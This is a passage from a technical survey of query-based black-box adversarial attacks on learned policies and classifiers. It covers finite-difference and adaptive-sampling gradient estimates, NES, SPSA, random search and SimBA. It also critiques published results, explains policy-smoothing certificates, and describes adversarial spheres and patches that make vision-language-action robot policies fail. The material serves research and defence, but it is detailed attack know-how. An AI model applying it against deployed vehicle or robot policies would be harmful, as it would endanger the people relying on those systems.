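| HalfCheetah, 8,257.1 | 0.01 | 980.1 | 1,021.5 | 1,273.6 |
| Hopper, 3,061.4 | 0.005 | 1,703.0 | 1,736.8 | 1,731.2 |
| Hopper, 3,061.4 | 0.01 | 1,687.2 | 1,694.4 | 1,711.3 |

On HalfCheetah at the smaller bound, finite differences reduced the return less than half as much as the true gradient did. This is odd because the standard version of HalfCheetah has only 17 inputs, so 34 queries should reproduce the gradient almost exactly. A badly chosen step, a difference between the two attacks' losses, or chance could explain the gap. Xiao and colleagues do not report how much the returns vary between runs, and the attack using the substitute model, which should be weaker, reduced the return more than the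 attack using the victim's own weights.

Another problem is that Xiao and colleagues label the MuJoCo figures as returns over the first 500 frames, but the unattacked returns match those the paper's appendix lists for whole episodes of 1,000 steps. If the attacked returns also cover whole episodes, only the label is wrong. If they cover 500 steps, the comparison with the unattacked policy is invalid. At its normal rate, Hopper would earn about 1,530 in 500 steps, which is less than it earned under any of these attacks. The Pong, Enduro and TORCS figures don't have this problem, because their unattacked returns are well below the whole-episode scores.

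### What the count of 14,112 leaves out

Xiao and colleagues calculate that a full estimate takes 84 × 84 × 2 = 14,112 queries, two for each pixel position. But the TORCS driving set-up comes from *Virtual to Real Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2017), whose network receives four consecutive frames with three colour channels each, so it takes 12 numbers at each position. That makes 84 × 84 × 12 = 84,672 inputs, and a separate central difference for each would take 169,344 queries, 12 times the reported number. The Atari networks take four grey frames, so they would need 56,448 queries.

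The paper does not explain the discrepancy. An attack could use only 14,112 queries by moving all 12 channels at a position together, which measures the sum of their slopes. This is a legitimate way to save queries, but it weakens the attack. Suppose one channel at a position has a slope of 2 and another has a slope of −1.5. Moving each by ε in its own best direction changes a linear loss by 3.5ε, while moving both together changes it by only 0.5ε. The attack could also measure and perturb only one channel. Either way, 14,112 queries are not enough to estimate the full gradient that the formula defines.

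Attackers have also grouped inputs deliberately. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that Bhagoji and colleagues used fewer queries against image classifiers by putting inputs into random groups, or by measuring slopes along principal components, the combinations of pixels that vary most across a set of images. Groups of ten cut the number of queries to a tenth, but opposite slopes within a group cancel. Neighbouring pixels and successive frames often look alike, but their slopes may still differ in sign.

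### Following steep pixels to their neighbours

Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of queries in a different way. They argued that networks process images in patches and that only some of their units respond to any given image, so steep slopes should lie close together. Their adaptive sampling method measures some pixels at random and then explores around the steep ones:

1. The attacker picks *k* pixels at random and measures the slope at each with two queries.
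2. The attacker keeps the pixels whose slopes are at least θ in absolute size, where θ is a threshold chosen in advance.
3. The attacker measures the slopes at the neighbours of those pixels, skipping any already measured.
4. The attacker keeps the steep neighbours, moves on to their neighbours, and repeats this for *n* iterations.

Pixels that the search never reaches get an estimated slope of zero. Under the usual convention that the sign of zero is zero, the attack leaves those pixels unchanged. Adaptive sampling therefore perturbs fewer pixels, as well as needing fewer queries.

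At ε = 0.05, the search used an average of 1,233 queries per frame with 10 iterations, 2,042 with 20, 3,513 with 40 and 5,926 with 100. Each pixel position takes two queries, so the search covered about 620 of the 7,056 positions (9 per cent) with 10 iterations and 2,960 (42 per cent) with 100. Xiao and colleagues conclude that roughly 1,000 to 6,000 queries achieve similar attack performance to the 14,112 needed to cover every position. Their TORCS results support this at the larger bound, where 10 iterations cut the return to 22.3. The attack needed more pixels at the smaller bound, where each pixel can change less. Ten iterations left the policy with a return of 220.6, nearly two fifths of normal, and the attacker needed about 3,500 queries to reduce it to 43.2.

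Xiao and colleagues also used adaptive sampling to design a printed patch for a small physical robot that steered by camera. The patch had to work from many viewpoints, so they combined slopes from several frames. With the patch directly in front of the robot, the attack succeeded from 50 per cent of viewing angles, compared with 55 per cent for a patch designed using the victim's weights. With the patch in four other positions, the success rates were 29 to 38 per cent, compared with 33 to 48 per cent for the patch designed using the weights.

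### When the neighbour search should help

Xiao and colleagues prove a condition under which their search finds steep pixels more often than random sampling does. Let ρ be the share of all pixels that are steep, so a random test finds a steep pixel with probability ρ. The proof assumes that the slopes of neighbouring pixels differ by at most some amount β. A very steep pixel, with a slope of at least θ + β, must then have a steep neighbour. A moderately steep one, with a slope between θ and θ + β, has a neighbour below the threshold with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>. If one iteration finds *A* very steep and *B* moderately steep pixels, the share of steep pixels among their neighbours is

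$$R = \frac{A + (1-p_1)\,B}{A + B} \ \ge\ 1 - p_1$$

The search therefore beats random sampling when 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub> is greater than ρ. If a tenth of the pixels are steep and *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.3, at least 70 of every 100 neighbours tested are steep, compared with 10 for random pixels. If steep pixels are scattered independently, *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and the moderately steep pixels give no advantage.

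The mathematics is sound, but the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because looking next to steep pixels helps if steep pixels tend to be next to each other. That tendency has to be tested on real policies, but the 2019 version of the paper illustrates it with a gradient from an image classifier. The proof also assumes that *p*<sub>1</sub> stays the same in every iteration, whereas a real search eventually reaches the edge of a cluster.

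The query counts offer some indirect evidence. The search measured about 40 new pixels per iteration between iterations 10 and 20, about 37 between 20 and 40, and about 20 between 40 and 100. The paper defines a pixel's neighbour as the next one in the list of inputs, so each steep pixel leads to at most one new measurement. The number of measurements per iteration could fall this slowly only if nearly all the neighbours were steep. Clustering would produce that pattern, but so would a threshold so low that most pixels pass it, in which case random sampling would do about as well. An attack that measured the same number of randomly chosen pixels would distinguish the two explanations, but Xiao and colleagues did not include one.

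They also derive a bound on the error of the estimated gradient. It assumes that the search has found all *S* pixels whose slopes reach the threshold:

$$\lVert \hat g - g \rVert_1 \ \le\ S\,C h^2 + (d - S)\,\theta$$

The left side is the sum of the absolute errors over all inputs, where *g* is the true gradient and *ĝ* is the estimate. The first term on the right is the error of the central differences, which shrinks as the step gets smaller. The second term allows for an error of up to θ for each pixel left out, and changing the step does not reduce it.

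The second term can easily dominate. With 7,056 pixels, a tenth of them steep, and θ = 0.01, the absolute slopes of the omitted pixels may add up to 63.5, while those of the steep pixels are guaranteed only to add up to at least 7.1. The attack could then miss most of the available effect, because a sign step changes a linear loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the pixels it moves. Lowering θ tightens the bound but requires the search to measure more pixels. The bound no longer applies if the search misses a steep cluster because none of the random starting pixels led to it.

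### Finite differences and real time

In their 2019 preprint, Xiao and colleagues suggest using finite-difference attacks to train more robust policies. They write that these attacks "can even run faster than traditional FGSM", the fast gradient sign method, because they avoid backpropagation. But in the preprint's table of attacks, they mark both the full estimate and adaptive sampling "Too slow" for real time, and the fast gradient sign method as fast enough. The published version omits the claim about speed and changes the entry for adaptive sampling to "slow".

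The table is right for images. The fast gradient sign method uses one forward pass and one backward pass, which takes roughly as much computation as one or two forward passes. A full estimate by finite differences takes 14,112 forward passes even by the paper's count. Finite differences would be faster only for a policy with a single input.

How long the queries take depends on the attacker's access. At one millisecond per reply, 14,112 queries take about 14 seconds and 1,233 take about 1.2 seconds, while an Atari agent makes a decision every 67 milliseconds. An attacker with a copy of the policy can process thousands of test inputs at once. This speeds up the full estimate more than adaptive sampling, because each iteration of adaptive sampling depends on the results of earlier ones. Xiao and colleagues also tried reusing one perturbation on later frames. *SEBA* (2025), a later attack on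 policies that observe images, trains a model to generate the perturbations instead of estimating a gradient for every frame.

### A delivery vehicle with seven inputs

Finite differences take far fewer queries when the observation is a short list of measurements. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked a DQN that manages the battery of an electric delivery vehicle and the combustion engine that can recharge it. The policy observes seven numbers: the time and distance travelled, the battery's charge, the fuel used, two position coordinates and the current setting for the expected length of the trip. The policy can raise or lower that setting by 5 or 10, or leave it unchanged. Estimating the full gradient takes 14 queries.

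The setting determines when the engine starts. The controller calculates a reference charge of 100 × (1 − 0.9 × distance travelled / expected distance) per cent, capped at 60 per cent, and starts the engine if the battery falls below that level. After 30 miles, an expected distance of 50 miles gives a reference of 46 per cent, and one of 40 miles gives 32.5 per cent. A policy wastes fuel if it sets the expected distance too high and risks running out of charge if it sets the distance too low.

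Wang and colleagues tested the attacks in a simulation based on 52 recorded delivery trips of 38 to 57 miles. They used a loss that rose as the policy's usual action became less likely, and a step of *h* = 0.0001. Averaged over the trips, the finite-difference attack lowered the policy's score by nearly as much as the fast gradient sign method with the true gradient. The fast gradient sign method did far more harm than either kind of random noise they tried. One kind shifted every input by ε with a random sign, which with seven inputs has a 1 in 128 chance of matching all the signs of the gradient.

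Wang and colleagues showed the practical effect on two trips, though these attacks used the victim's weights. On a 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, a version of the attack that limits the perturbation's Euclidean norm, with ε = 0.05, made the vehicle burn 2.65 litres. On a 50-mile trip, the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.02 made the policy lower the expected distance when it should have raised it to protect the battery.

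Finite differences also measure how steep each slope is, so they allow the concentrated version of the attack that Huang and colleagues used on Atari. When Wang and colleagues tried this version with the true gradient, moving one input by 7ε and leaving the other six alone, it was again the most harmful in most cases, but also the easiest to detect. Their results are averages, so they do not guarantee harm on every trip. The attacker also still needs side queries. An attacker who intercepts the vehicle's messages to a policy in the cloud could alter the observation, but might not be able to get 14 extra replies before the policy acts.

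An attacker does not have to test inputs one by one, even when observations are low-dimensional. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms* (2023), Zhang, Azad and colleagues attacked motorway driving policies that observe vehicles' positions and speeds. They estimated the gradient by moving all the inputs at once in random directions.

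## Gradient estimates from random directions

An attacker who moves every input at once needs only two queries to estimate a gradient, however many inputs the observation has. The attacker draws a random direction *u*, which is a list of *d* random numbers, and measures the loss a small step *h* either way along it:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(s+hu)-L(s-hu)}{2h}\,u$$

The fraction estimates the slope of the loss along *u*. That slope is *g* · *u*, the sum over all inputs of each input's slope times its movement. Multiplying the estimate by *u* gives *d* numbers, one estimated slope for each input. A single estimate is mostly error because each input's estimated slope includes the effects of all the other inputs. If the entries of *u* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, these errors cancel on average and leave the true gradient *g*.

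The policy with two inputs shows how the errors cancel. Its log-odds of action A are 3*x* − *y*, and the observation is (0.2, 0.1). With *h* = 0.01, raising both inputs by *h* gives log-odds of 0.52, and lowering both gives 0.48. The slope is therefore 2 and the estimate is (2, 2), which has the wrong sign for *y*. Raising *x* while lowering *y* gives 0.54 and the reverse gives 0.46, so the slope is 4 and the estimate is (4, −4). The average of the two estimates is (3, −1), the true gradient.

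### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked image classifiers with natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws each entry of *u* from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. NES estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of *L* over random inputs around *s*:

$$L_h(s) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[L(s+hu)\big], \qquad \nabla L_h(s) = \frac{1}{h}\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(s+hu)\,u\big]$$

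The second formula follows from treating the test input *z* = *s* + *hu* as a draw from a normal distribution centred on *s*. The logarithm of the density at *z* has slope (*z* − *s*)/*h*² = *u*/*h* with respect to the centre. Weighting each loss by this slope and averaging the results gives the gradient without differentiating *L*.

One query per direction is enough in principle, but the estimate then contains the term *L*(*s*)*u*/*h*, which averages to zero but has high variance. With a loss of 1 and *h* = 0.01, this term adds an error of about 100 to every slope. Ilyas and colleagues removed it by pairing each direction *u* with −*u*, which gives the two-point estimate above.

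Subtracting *L*(*s*) from each one-sided query also removes the term. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) proved that this version is identical to REINFORCE, a classic algorithm for training policies, applied to a task that ends after one action. The attacker's test input corresponds to the action, and *L*(*s*) corresponds to what is called a baseline in reinforcement learning.

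Smoothing can create a useful gradient where the original loss has none. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a loss that included caption length, which has no useful gradient because it is a whole number. With gradients estimated from paired Gaussian directions, the attack made image-captioning models write up to 128 per cent more.

The same applies to a policy that returns only a discrete action. If a flat boundary lies at distance *D* from the observation, a random step crosses it with probability Φ(−*D*/*h*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below *x*. The probability is 16 per cent when *D* = *h*, but only about 3 in 10 million when *D* = 5*h*. The attacker therefore needs a step comparable in size to the distance from the boundary.

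Ilyas and colleagues used this idea on a classifier that returned only a label. They replaced the missing score with the share of randomly altered copies of the image that received the target label. With ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded on 90 per cent of ImageNet photographs, with a median of 2.7 million queries. When the classifier returned its probabilities, NES succeeded on 99.2 per cent, with a median of 11,550 queries.

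### Simultaneous perturbation

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) moves every input up or down by *h*, choosing each sign at random. It takes two queries per estimate, while the coordinate-wise method takes 2*d* (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). The original formula divides the change in the loss by each entry of *u* instead of multiplying by it. The result is the same for entries of +1 and −1, but an entry drawn from a normal distribution can be so close to zero that dividing by it gives an enormous slope. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues chose random signs for this reason in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), though they thought the choice between SPSA and NES relatively unimportant.

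An attacker who must submit 8-bit images can use SPSA with a step of one grey level, but has to round Gaussian steps.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to test defences that made gradients hard to compute. One of them, PixelDefend, cleaned each image through a long optimisation before it was classified, which made the gradients vanish during backpropagation. The classifier's accuracy was 75 per cent against the strongest attack in the original evaluation, but 10 per cent against SPSA. SPSA needs only the final output, so it does not depend on backpropagation.

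### How accuracy depends on the number of inputs

The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients measures the estimate's accuracy. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. To find it for *n* Gaussian directions, suppose that the loss is linear and *g* has length 1. Write *a*<sub>i</sub> = *g* · *u*<sub>i</sub>, which is a standard normal number. The estimate is then

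$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i u_i$$

Its component along *g* is the average of the *a*<sub>i</sub>², which has mean 1. Its squared length has mean

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\big[\,n(d+2) + n(n-1)\,\big] = \frac{n+d+1}{n}$$

The *d* + 2 comes from multiplying each direction's term by itself. The part along *g* contributes the mean of *a*<sub>i</sub>⁴, which is 3, and the other *d* − 1 dimensions contribute 1 each. The *n*(*n* − 1) products of different directions also contribute 1 each, since on average two terms share only their component along *g*. Dividing the component by the length gives

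$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}}$$

For SPSA, *d* − 1 replaces *d* + 1, which hardly matters for an image.

With 100 random directions, or 200 queries, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.12 for the 7,056 pixels of one Atari frame and 0.06 for the full stack of 28,224. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 for one frame takes about 2,350 directions. With 7,056 directions, or 14,112 queries, the cosine is 0.71, whereas central differences taken one pixel at a time recover the gradient of a linear loss exactly with the same number of queries. Random directions are therefore a poor way to get a complete gradient, but they have an advantage for rough estimates from fewer queries.

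Even that advantage depends on how the perturbation is limited. Measuring 100 randomly chosen pixels one at a time also gives a cosine of about 0.12. But if every pixel may change by ε, an attacker who knows the slopes of only 100 pixels leaves the other 6,956 unchanged and, when all slopes are equally steep, achieves 1.4 per cent of the full effect. The estimate from 100 random directions gives every pixel a sign, and about 54.7 per cent of the signs are right, which is enough to achieve 9.5 per cent of the full effect.

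*Prior Convictions* proves that NES comes close to the least-squares estimate, which has the smallest error when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. To do much better, the attacker needs some prior knowledge of the gradient.

### Why rough estimates can be enough

*Prior Convictions* also tested how accurate the gradient's signs need to be for an attack. It set a random 20 per cent of the signs correctly and chose the others by coin toss, so about 60 per cent were right. A single step with ε = 0.05 still made the classifier mislabel more than 60 per cent of ImageNet photographs. For an Atari frame whose gradient has the same magnitude at every pixel, getting 60 per cent of the signs right takes about 450 random directions, or 900 queries.

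An attacker can also take many small steps, estimating the gradient again at each one. Ilyas and colleagues moved every pixel slightly in the estimated direction, then clipped any change larger than ε. If the true gradient stays nearly the same from step to step, the errors in successive estimates cancel just as they do within one estimate. Twenty steps with 100 directions each are then about as accurate as one estimate from 2,000 directions, which has a cosine of 0.47 with the true gradient. This assumption is reasonable for images, since *Prior Convictions* measured a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack. The similarity between steps helps explain why 11,550 queries were enough against a classifier with 268,203 inputs. Estimating the full gradient once by one-sided differences would take over 20 times as many.

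Against a policy, the cancellation continues only while the attacker can make side queries on the same observation. The loss has a new gradient at the next observation, but the previous perturbation may still be a useful starting point if the two frames are similar.

### Searching a smaller space

Accuracy depends on *n*/*d*, so the attacker can improve it by searching fewer dimensions. A 10 by 10 patch in one grey frame has 100 inputs, and 100 directions give a cosine of 0.71. If only the patch can change, the attacker loses nothing by ignoring the other pixels.

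If the whole image can change, a smaller search excludes some useful perturbations. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, worked out the trade-off for attacks that receive only a label and estimate the gradient at a boundary. For *n* directions within a space of *m* dimensions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\cos(\hat g, g)] \approx c\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

Here ρ is the length of the part of the gradient that lies in the smaller space, divided by the gradient's full length. The constant *c* is about 0.8 and reflects the information lost when the reply is only yes or no. With 100 directions and all 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet image, the cosine is about 0.02. Li and colleagues found that a space with a sixteenth as many dimensions could hold half the gradient's length. Their formula then gives a cosine of about 0.04, although they report 0.06.

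A smaller space chosen at random gives no benefit, because ρ falls as fast as √*m*. The space has to suit the gradient, and Li and colleagues tried coarse grids, low spatial frequencies and the main directions of variation in other models' gradients.

For an Atari frame, moving blocks of 4 by 4 pixels together reduces 7,056 dimensions to 441. With 100 directions and exact scores, the cosine is 0.43ρ, which is higher than in a search over all 7,056 dimensions if ρ is above about 0.28. On ImageNet, *Prior Convictions* combined coarse tiles with information from earlier steps. With a cap of 10,000 queries per image, its successful attacks took 1,117 queries on average, compared with 1,735 for NES, and its failure rate was 4.6 per cent, compared with 22.2 for NES.

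An attacker can also search over the latent codes of an image generator, the short lists of numbers from which it produces images. This restricts the attack to images the generator can make, which may look more natural.

### Noisy replies and the size of the step

If each measured loss has random noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the slope along *u* is σ/(√2 *h*), the same as for a single input. The signal is much larger, however. Moving all the inputs of an Atari frame by *h* typically changes the loss 84 times as much as moving one input, since 84 is the square root of 7,056. Let *q* be the noise in the slope divided by ‖*g*‖, the gradient's length. The cosine becomes

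$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1+dq^2}}, \qquad q = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,h\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

When *q* = 1, the attacker needs about twice as many directions as without noise. Noise affects coordinate-wise differences far more. With *q* = 1 and 14,112 queries, they give a cosine of only 0.012 for an Atari frame, compared with 0.58 for random directions.

As with coordinate-wise differences, the best step size *h* balances the noise error, which is proportional to 1/*h*, against the truncation error from treating a curved loss as straight, which is proportional to *h*². If the noise grows a thousandfold, the best step is only ten times as large, and the remaining error is a hundred times as large. The truncation error is usually greater than when a single input is changed, because moving every input by about *h* makes the total step much longer. An attacker rarely knows the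 size of either error in advance, so has to tune *h* by trial. With a fixed number of queries, trying a new direction is better than repeating an old one, because a new direction both averages out the noise and covers more of the space.

### Policies that act at random

When a policy samples its actions and the reply contains only the sampled action, repeating a query can return a different reply. The attacker can record 1 if the action differs from the usual one, *o*, and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these values is 1 − π(*o* | *s* + δ), which varies smoothly with the perturbation δ. The attacker can therefore estimate a slope, which a policy with one fixed action per observation would not provide, but each value is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 when π(*o* | *s* + δ) is one half.

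If a random step changes this probability by about two percentage points, *q* is about 18, and the attacker needs about 31,000 directions, or 63,000 queries, to match the accuracy of 100 directions without noise. If a larger step changes the probability by ten points, about 1,350 directions are enough.

Some defenders also randomise a model's outputs to try to stop NES, as in *Output Randomization* (2021). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that randomised models were then the most common kind to defeat existing gradient-free attacks. But random noise with a fixed average leaves the gradient in place and multiplies the number of directions needed by about 1 + *q*², as long as that number is small compared with *d*.

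Uesato and colleagues showed that an attacker can target the average behaviour of a randomised model. They attacked a defence that randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. By optimising the expected loss over these random changes, they reduced accuracy from 36 per cent to about 1 per cent. Because they used true gradients, the result shows that harmful perturbations still existed under the defence, but not how many queries an attacker would need to find them.

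### Guarantees from policy smoothing

Adding noise to the observation instead of the output can give a guarantee that holds however many queries the attacker makes. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ to every input at each time step, during both training and use. They limit the attacker's total perturbation over the episode to a Euclidean length *B*:

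$$\sqrt{\sum_{t}\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2} \le B$$

The attacker can divide this budget between time steps in any way. Take any event, such as winning a game, that has probability at least *p* without an attack. Kumar and colleagues prove that its probability under attack is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\lambda\big)$$

If the policy wins 90 per cent of games and *B* equals λ, it still wins at least 61 per cent. If *B* is twice λ, the guarantee drops to 24 per cent.

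The proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by choosing perturbations at random. It then shows that, in the worst case, spreading the budget over many steps does no more damage than using it all on one input at the first step. The problem then reduces to comparing two normal distributions with the same spread and centres *B* apart, and the formula measures how well an observer could distinguish them.

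The bound covers every sequence of perturbations within the budget, including those an attacker chooses after seeing earlier states, actions and noise, so it holds however well the attacker estimates gradients. It assumes that the attacker chooses each perturbation without knowing that step's noise, so a predictable random-number generator would break the guarantee.

Kumar and colleagues bounded the expected return by playing 10,000 episodes without an attack and estimating the probability of exceeding each possible return. They then lowered each probability with the formula and combined the results. In Cartpole, the agent earns one point for each step it keeps a pole balanced, so the expected return is the sum of its chances of surviving to each step.

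Kumar and colleagues tested DQNs on Cartpole, Freeway and a version of Pong that ended after one point, and a DDPG policy on Mountain Car. For Cartpole and one-point Pong, the guaranteed return of the smoothed agents was higher than the return undefended agents got when attacked using their own gradients. They also attacked the smoothed agents, averaging gradients over 128 noise draws. The smoothed agents did much better than their guarantees, but this may only mean that the attack was weak.

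The guarantee was too weak to be useful for a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 points. The bound accounts for environments where one early mistake ruins every later reward, whereas each point in Pong is nearly independent of the earlier ones. An attacker needs a larger total budget to affect more points, but the noise the policy can tolerate does not grow with the length of the game.

The guarantee is also weak against small changes to every pixel. Changing all 7,056 pixels of each new frame by 0.001 for 100 steps, roughly the duration of one point in Pong, gives a total length of 0.84. With λ = 0.2, a policy that wins 99 per cent of the time without an attack is then guaranteed to win only about 3 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues used changes this small in their attacks on undefended Atari agents.

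*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to attacks that change the agent's actions, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) extends it by training agents to be provably robust to larger perturbations.

### Two attacks on robot policies in 2026

Two studies from 2026 applied these estimators to vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In both, the attacker prepares a single object or patch in advance, so the attack makes no queries while the robot is working.

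Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used SPSA to design the texture of a 3 cm-radius sphere. The attack targeted two models, Pi0 and RDT, which controlled a two-armed robot in 13 simulated tasks, such as opening a laptop or grabbing a roller. The hard version of each task added clutter and varied the lighting. The texture had 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values. For each model and task, the attack ran 500 iterations with two perturbed runs of the task per iteration, or up to 26,000 runs across both models and all tasks. Each run contained many queries to the policy. The optimisation took about a week on one high-end graphics processor.

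A single SPSA estimate in 49,152 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.005. The 13,000 pairs of runs together would give about 0.46 if the gradient never changed and the runs had no noise, which is optimistic for 13 different tasks. The sphere nevertheless did considerable harm:

| Victim and tasks | Success without sphere | Success with sphere | Drop, full attack | Drop, jerky-movement loss only |
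|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 points | 8.2 points |
| RDT, hard | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 points | 7.7 points |
| Pi0, easy | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 points | 11.6 points |
| Pi0, hard | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 points | 8.1 points |

The success rates are averages of the individual task results and differ slightly from the averages printed in the paper. The full loss combined task failure, distance from the normal path, jerky movement and a small penalty for conspicuous textures. Using only task failure as the loss lowered success rates by just 15 to 19 points, so the more detailed feedback about movement helped.

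Yang and colleagues did not test a plain sphere, which might distract the robot by itself. The last column gives some idea of the size of this effect, because spheres of the same size with textures optimised only for jerky movement caused drops of 8 to 12 points. Unless a plain sphere is more harmful than these, most of the damage came from the full attack's texture. On a physical robot doing five of the tasks, the sphere lowered average success from 43.2 to 17.6 per cent for RDT and from 60.2 to 28.4 per cent for Pi0.

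Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, searched for adversarial patches in the latent code of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. Their attack, DURA, starts from an ordinary picture and tries to make a robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still. At each stage, it adds Gaussian noise to the code, generates candidate patches and measures how far the robot's predicted actions are from the target. It then estimates the gradient from these distances with a score-function estimator, the one-sided form of NES with a baseline.

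Han and colleagues attacked OpenVLA and π0-FAST on four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They count 2,048 queries per update and 100 updates, or 204,800 queries per patch. However, their formula averages each candidate's loss over a batch of frames. If a batch has 16 frames, as in their timing tests, the policy processes about 3.3 million inputs per patch.

They call a failed task a successful attack, so the policies' ordinary failures also count. The comparison with an ordinary patch is therefore the most useful:

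| Victim | Failures, no patch | Failures, ordinary patch | Failures, NES on pixels | Failures, DURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 42.3% | 86.0% |
| π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 31.3% | 100.0% |

With as many queries as DURA, NES on the patch's pixels did little more harm to OpenVLA than an ordinary patch. The lower dimension of the latent code may explain much of DURA's advantage, but the two methods also differ in starting points and step sizes, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. In one test, increasing the queries per update from 128 to 2,048 raised the failure rate under DURA from 49 to 100 per cent, while the rate under pixel-based NES stayed between 40 and 48 per cent.

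All four victim policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The estimators use only inputs and outputs, so they work the same way on either kind of policy, but the success rates may not carry over. A policy trained only by imitation also has no Q-values to identify the most harmful action. Yang and colleagues instead measured the robot's movements and whether it completed the task, while Han and colleagues chose the target action themselves.

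## Random and evolutionary search

An attacker can also improve a perturbation by trial and error, without estimating a gradient. In random search, the attacker proposes a random change *v* to the current perturbation δ, queries the victim policy with the result, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. If *L* is a loss the attacker wants to raise, such as the margin, the rule is

$$\delta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \delta + v & \text{if } L(\delta + v) > L(\delta) \\ \delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

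In the policy with two inputs, the log-odds of action A are 0.5 at (0.2, 0.1), and the attacker wants them below 0. Raising *x* by 0.05 gives 0.65, so the attacker discards that change. Lowering *x* by 0.05 gives 0.35, so the attacker keeps that change and makes the next proposal from there, without calculating that the slope in *x* is 3.

Evolutionary search applies the same principle to several candidates at once. The attacker keeps the best ones and makes new candidates by combining and altering them.

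### How search differs from averaging

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) compares gradient estimation with random search. A gradient estimator uses every random direction it tries, including those that make the loss worse. Random search uses only the sign of the change in loss and discards proposals that fail, but it can update the perturbation after every query instead of waiting for a batch.

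Random search and gradient estimation are about equally efficient on a smooth loss. Suppose the loss is linear and the attacker makes *q* queries, far fewer than the number of inputs *d*. Averaging two-point gradient estimates gives a cosine with the true gradient of about 0.71√(*q*/*d*). Random search that tries each direction one way, then the opposite way if the first fails, gives about 0.65√(*q*/*d*). Ignoring the size of each slope lowers the cosine by a fifth for the same number of directions, but each direction takes 1.5 queries on average instead of 2.

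Random and evolutionary search have a clearer advantage over gradient estimation when the gradient is misleading or doesn't exist. A jagged loss can rise over the tiny step used to estimate the gradient but fall over a step large enough to be useful. If the attacker may change only a few pixels, the main decision is which pixels to change, and that choice is discrete, so it has no gradient.

In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier of handwritten digits whose gradients mislead attackers, limiting perturbations to a Euclidean length of 2.5. The classifier's accuracy was 36.0 per cent under a standard gradient attack with 100 random restarts and 32.4 per cent under Bandits, the query attack from *Prior Convictions*. Square Attack, their random search, reduced it to 2.4 per cent. But accuracy was 75.8 per cent under SimBA, an earlier random search,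 so the choice of proposals matters as much as the decision to use random search.

When a query returns only a discrete action, the loss stays flat until a perturbation changes that action. Until then, random and evolutionary search are blind guessing.

### SimBA

The Simple Black-box Attack, or SimBA, tests one direction at a time. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced it for image classifiers in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. It works as follows:

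1. The attacker chooses a set of directions at right angles to one another, each of length 1. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel.
2. The attacker picks an unused direction at random, moves the image a step *r* along it and queries the model.
3. If the probability of the original label falls, the attacker keeps the step. Otherwise, the attacker tries the same step the opposite way and keeps that if it lowers the probability.
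4. If neither way helps, the attacker drops the direction. The search continues with new directions until the label changes.

The method took 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average. Because the directions are at right angles, *K* accepted steps of length *r* produce a perturbation of Euclidean length *r*√*K*, so 400 steps of 0.2 give a length of 4.

SimBA needs only the probability of the original label or action from each reply, but that probability must be precise enough to show a small change. Changing a single pixel often has too little effect. In a test on an ImageNet photograph, either adding or subtracting a single-pixel change lowered the probability in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for low-frequency wave patterns spread across the image. Rounding a policy's probabilities could hide many of the single-pixel effects.

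Lowering the original action's probability doesn't guarantee that the policy will choose a different action. Square Attack instead minimizes the margin, which is the original action's score minus the highest score among the other actions. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) notes that the margin implicitly guides Square Attack towards the nearest decision boundary, and that the search drifts when the attack uses cross-entropy.

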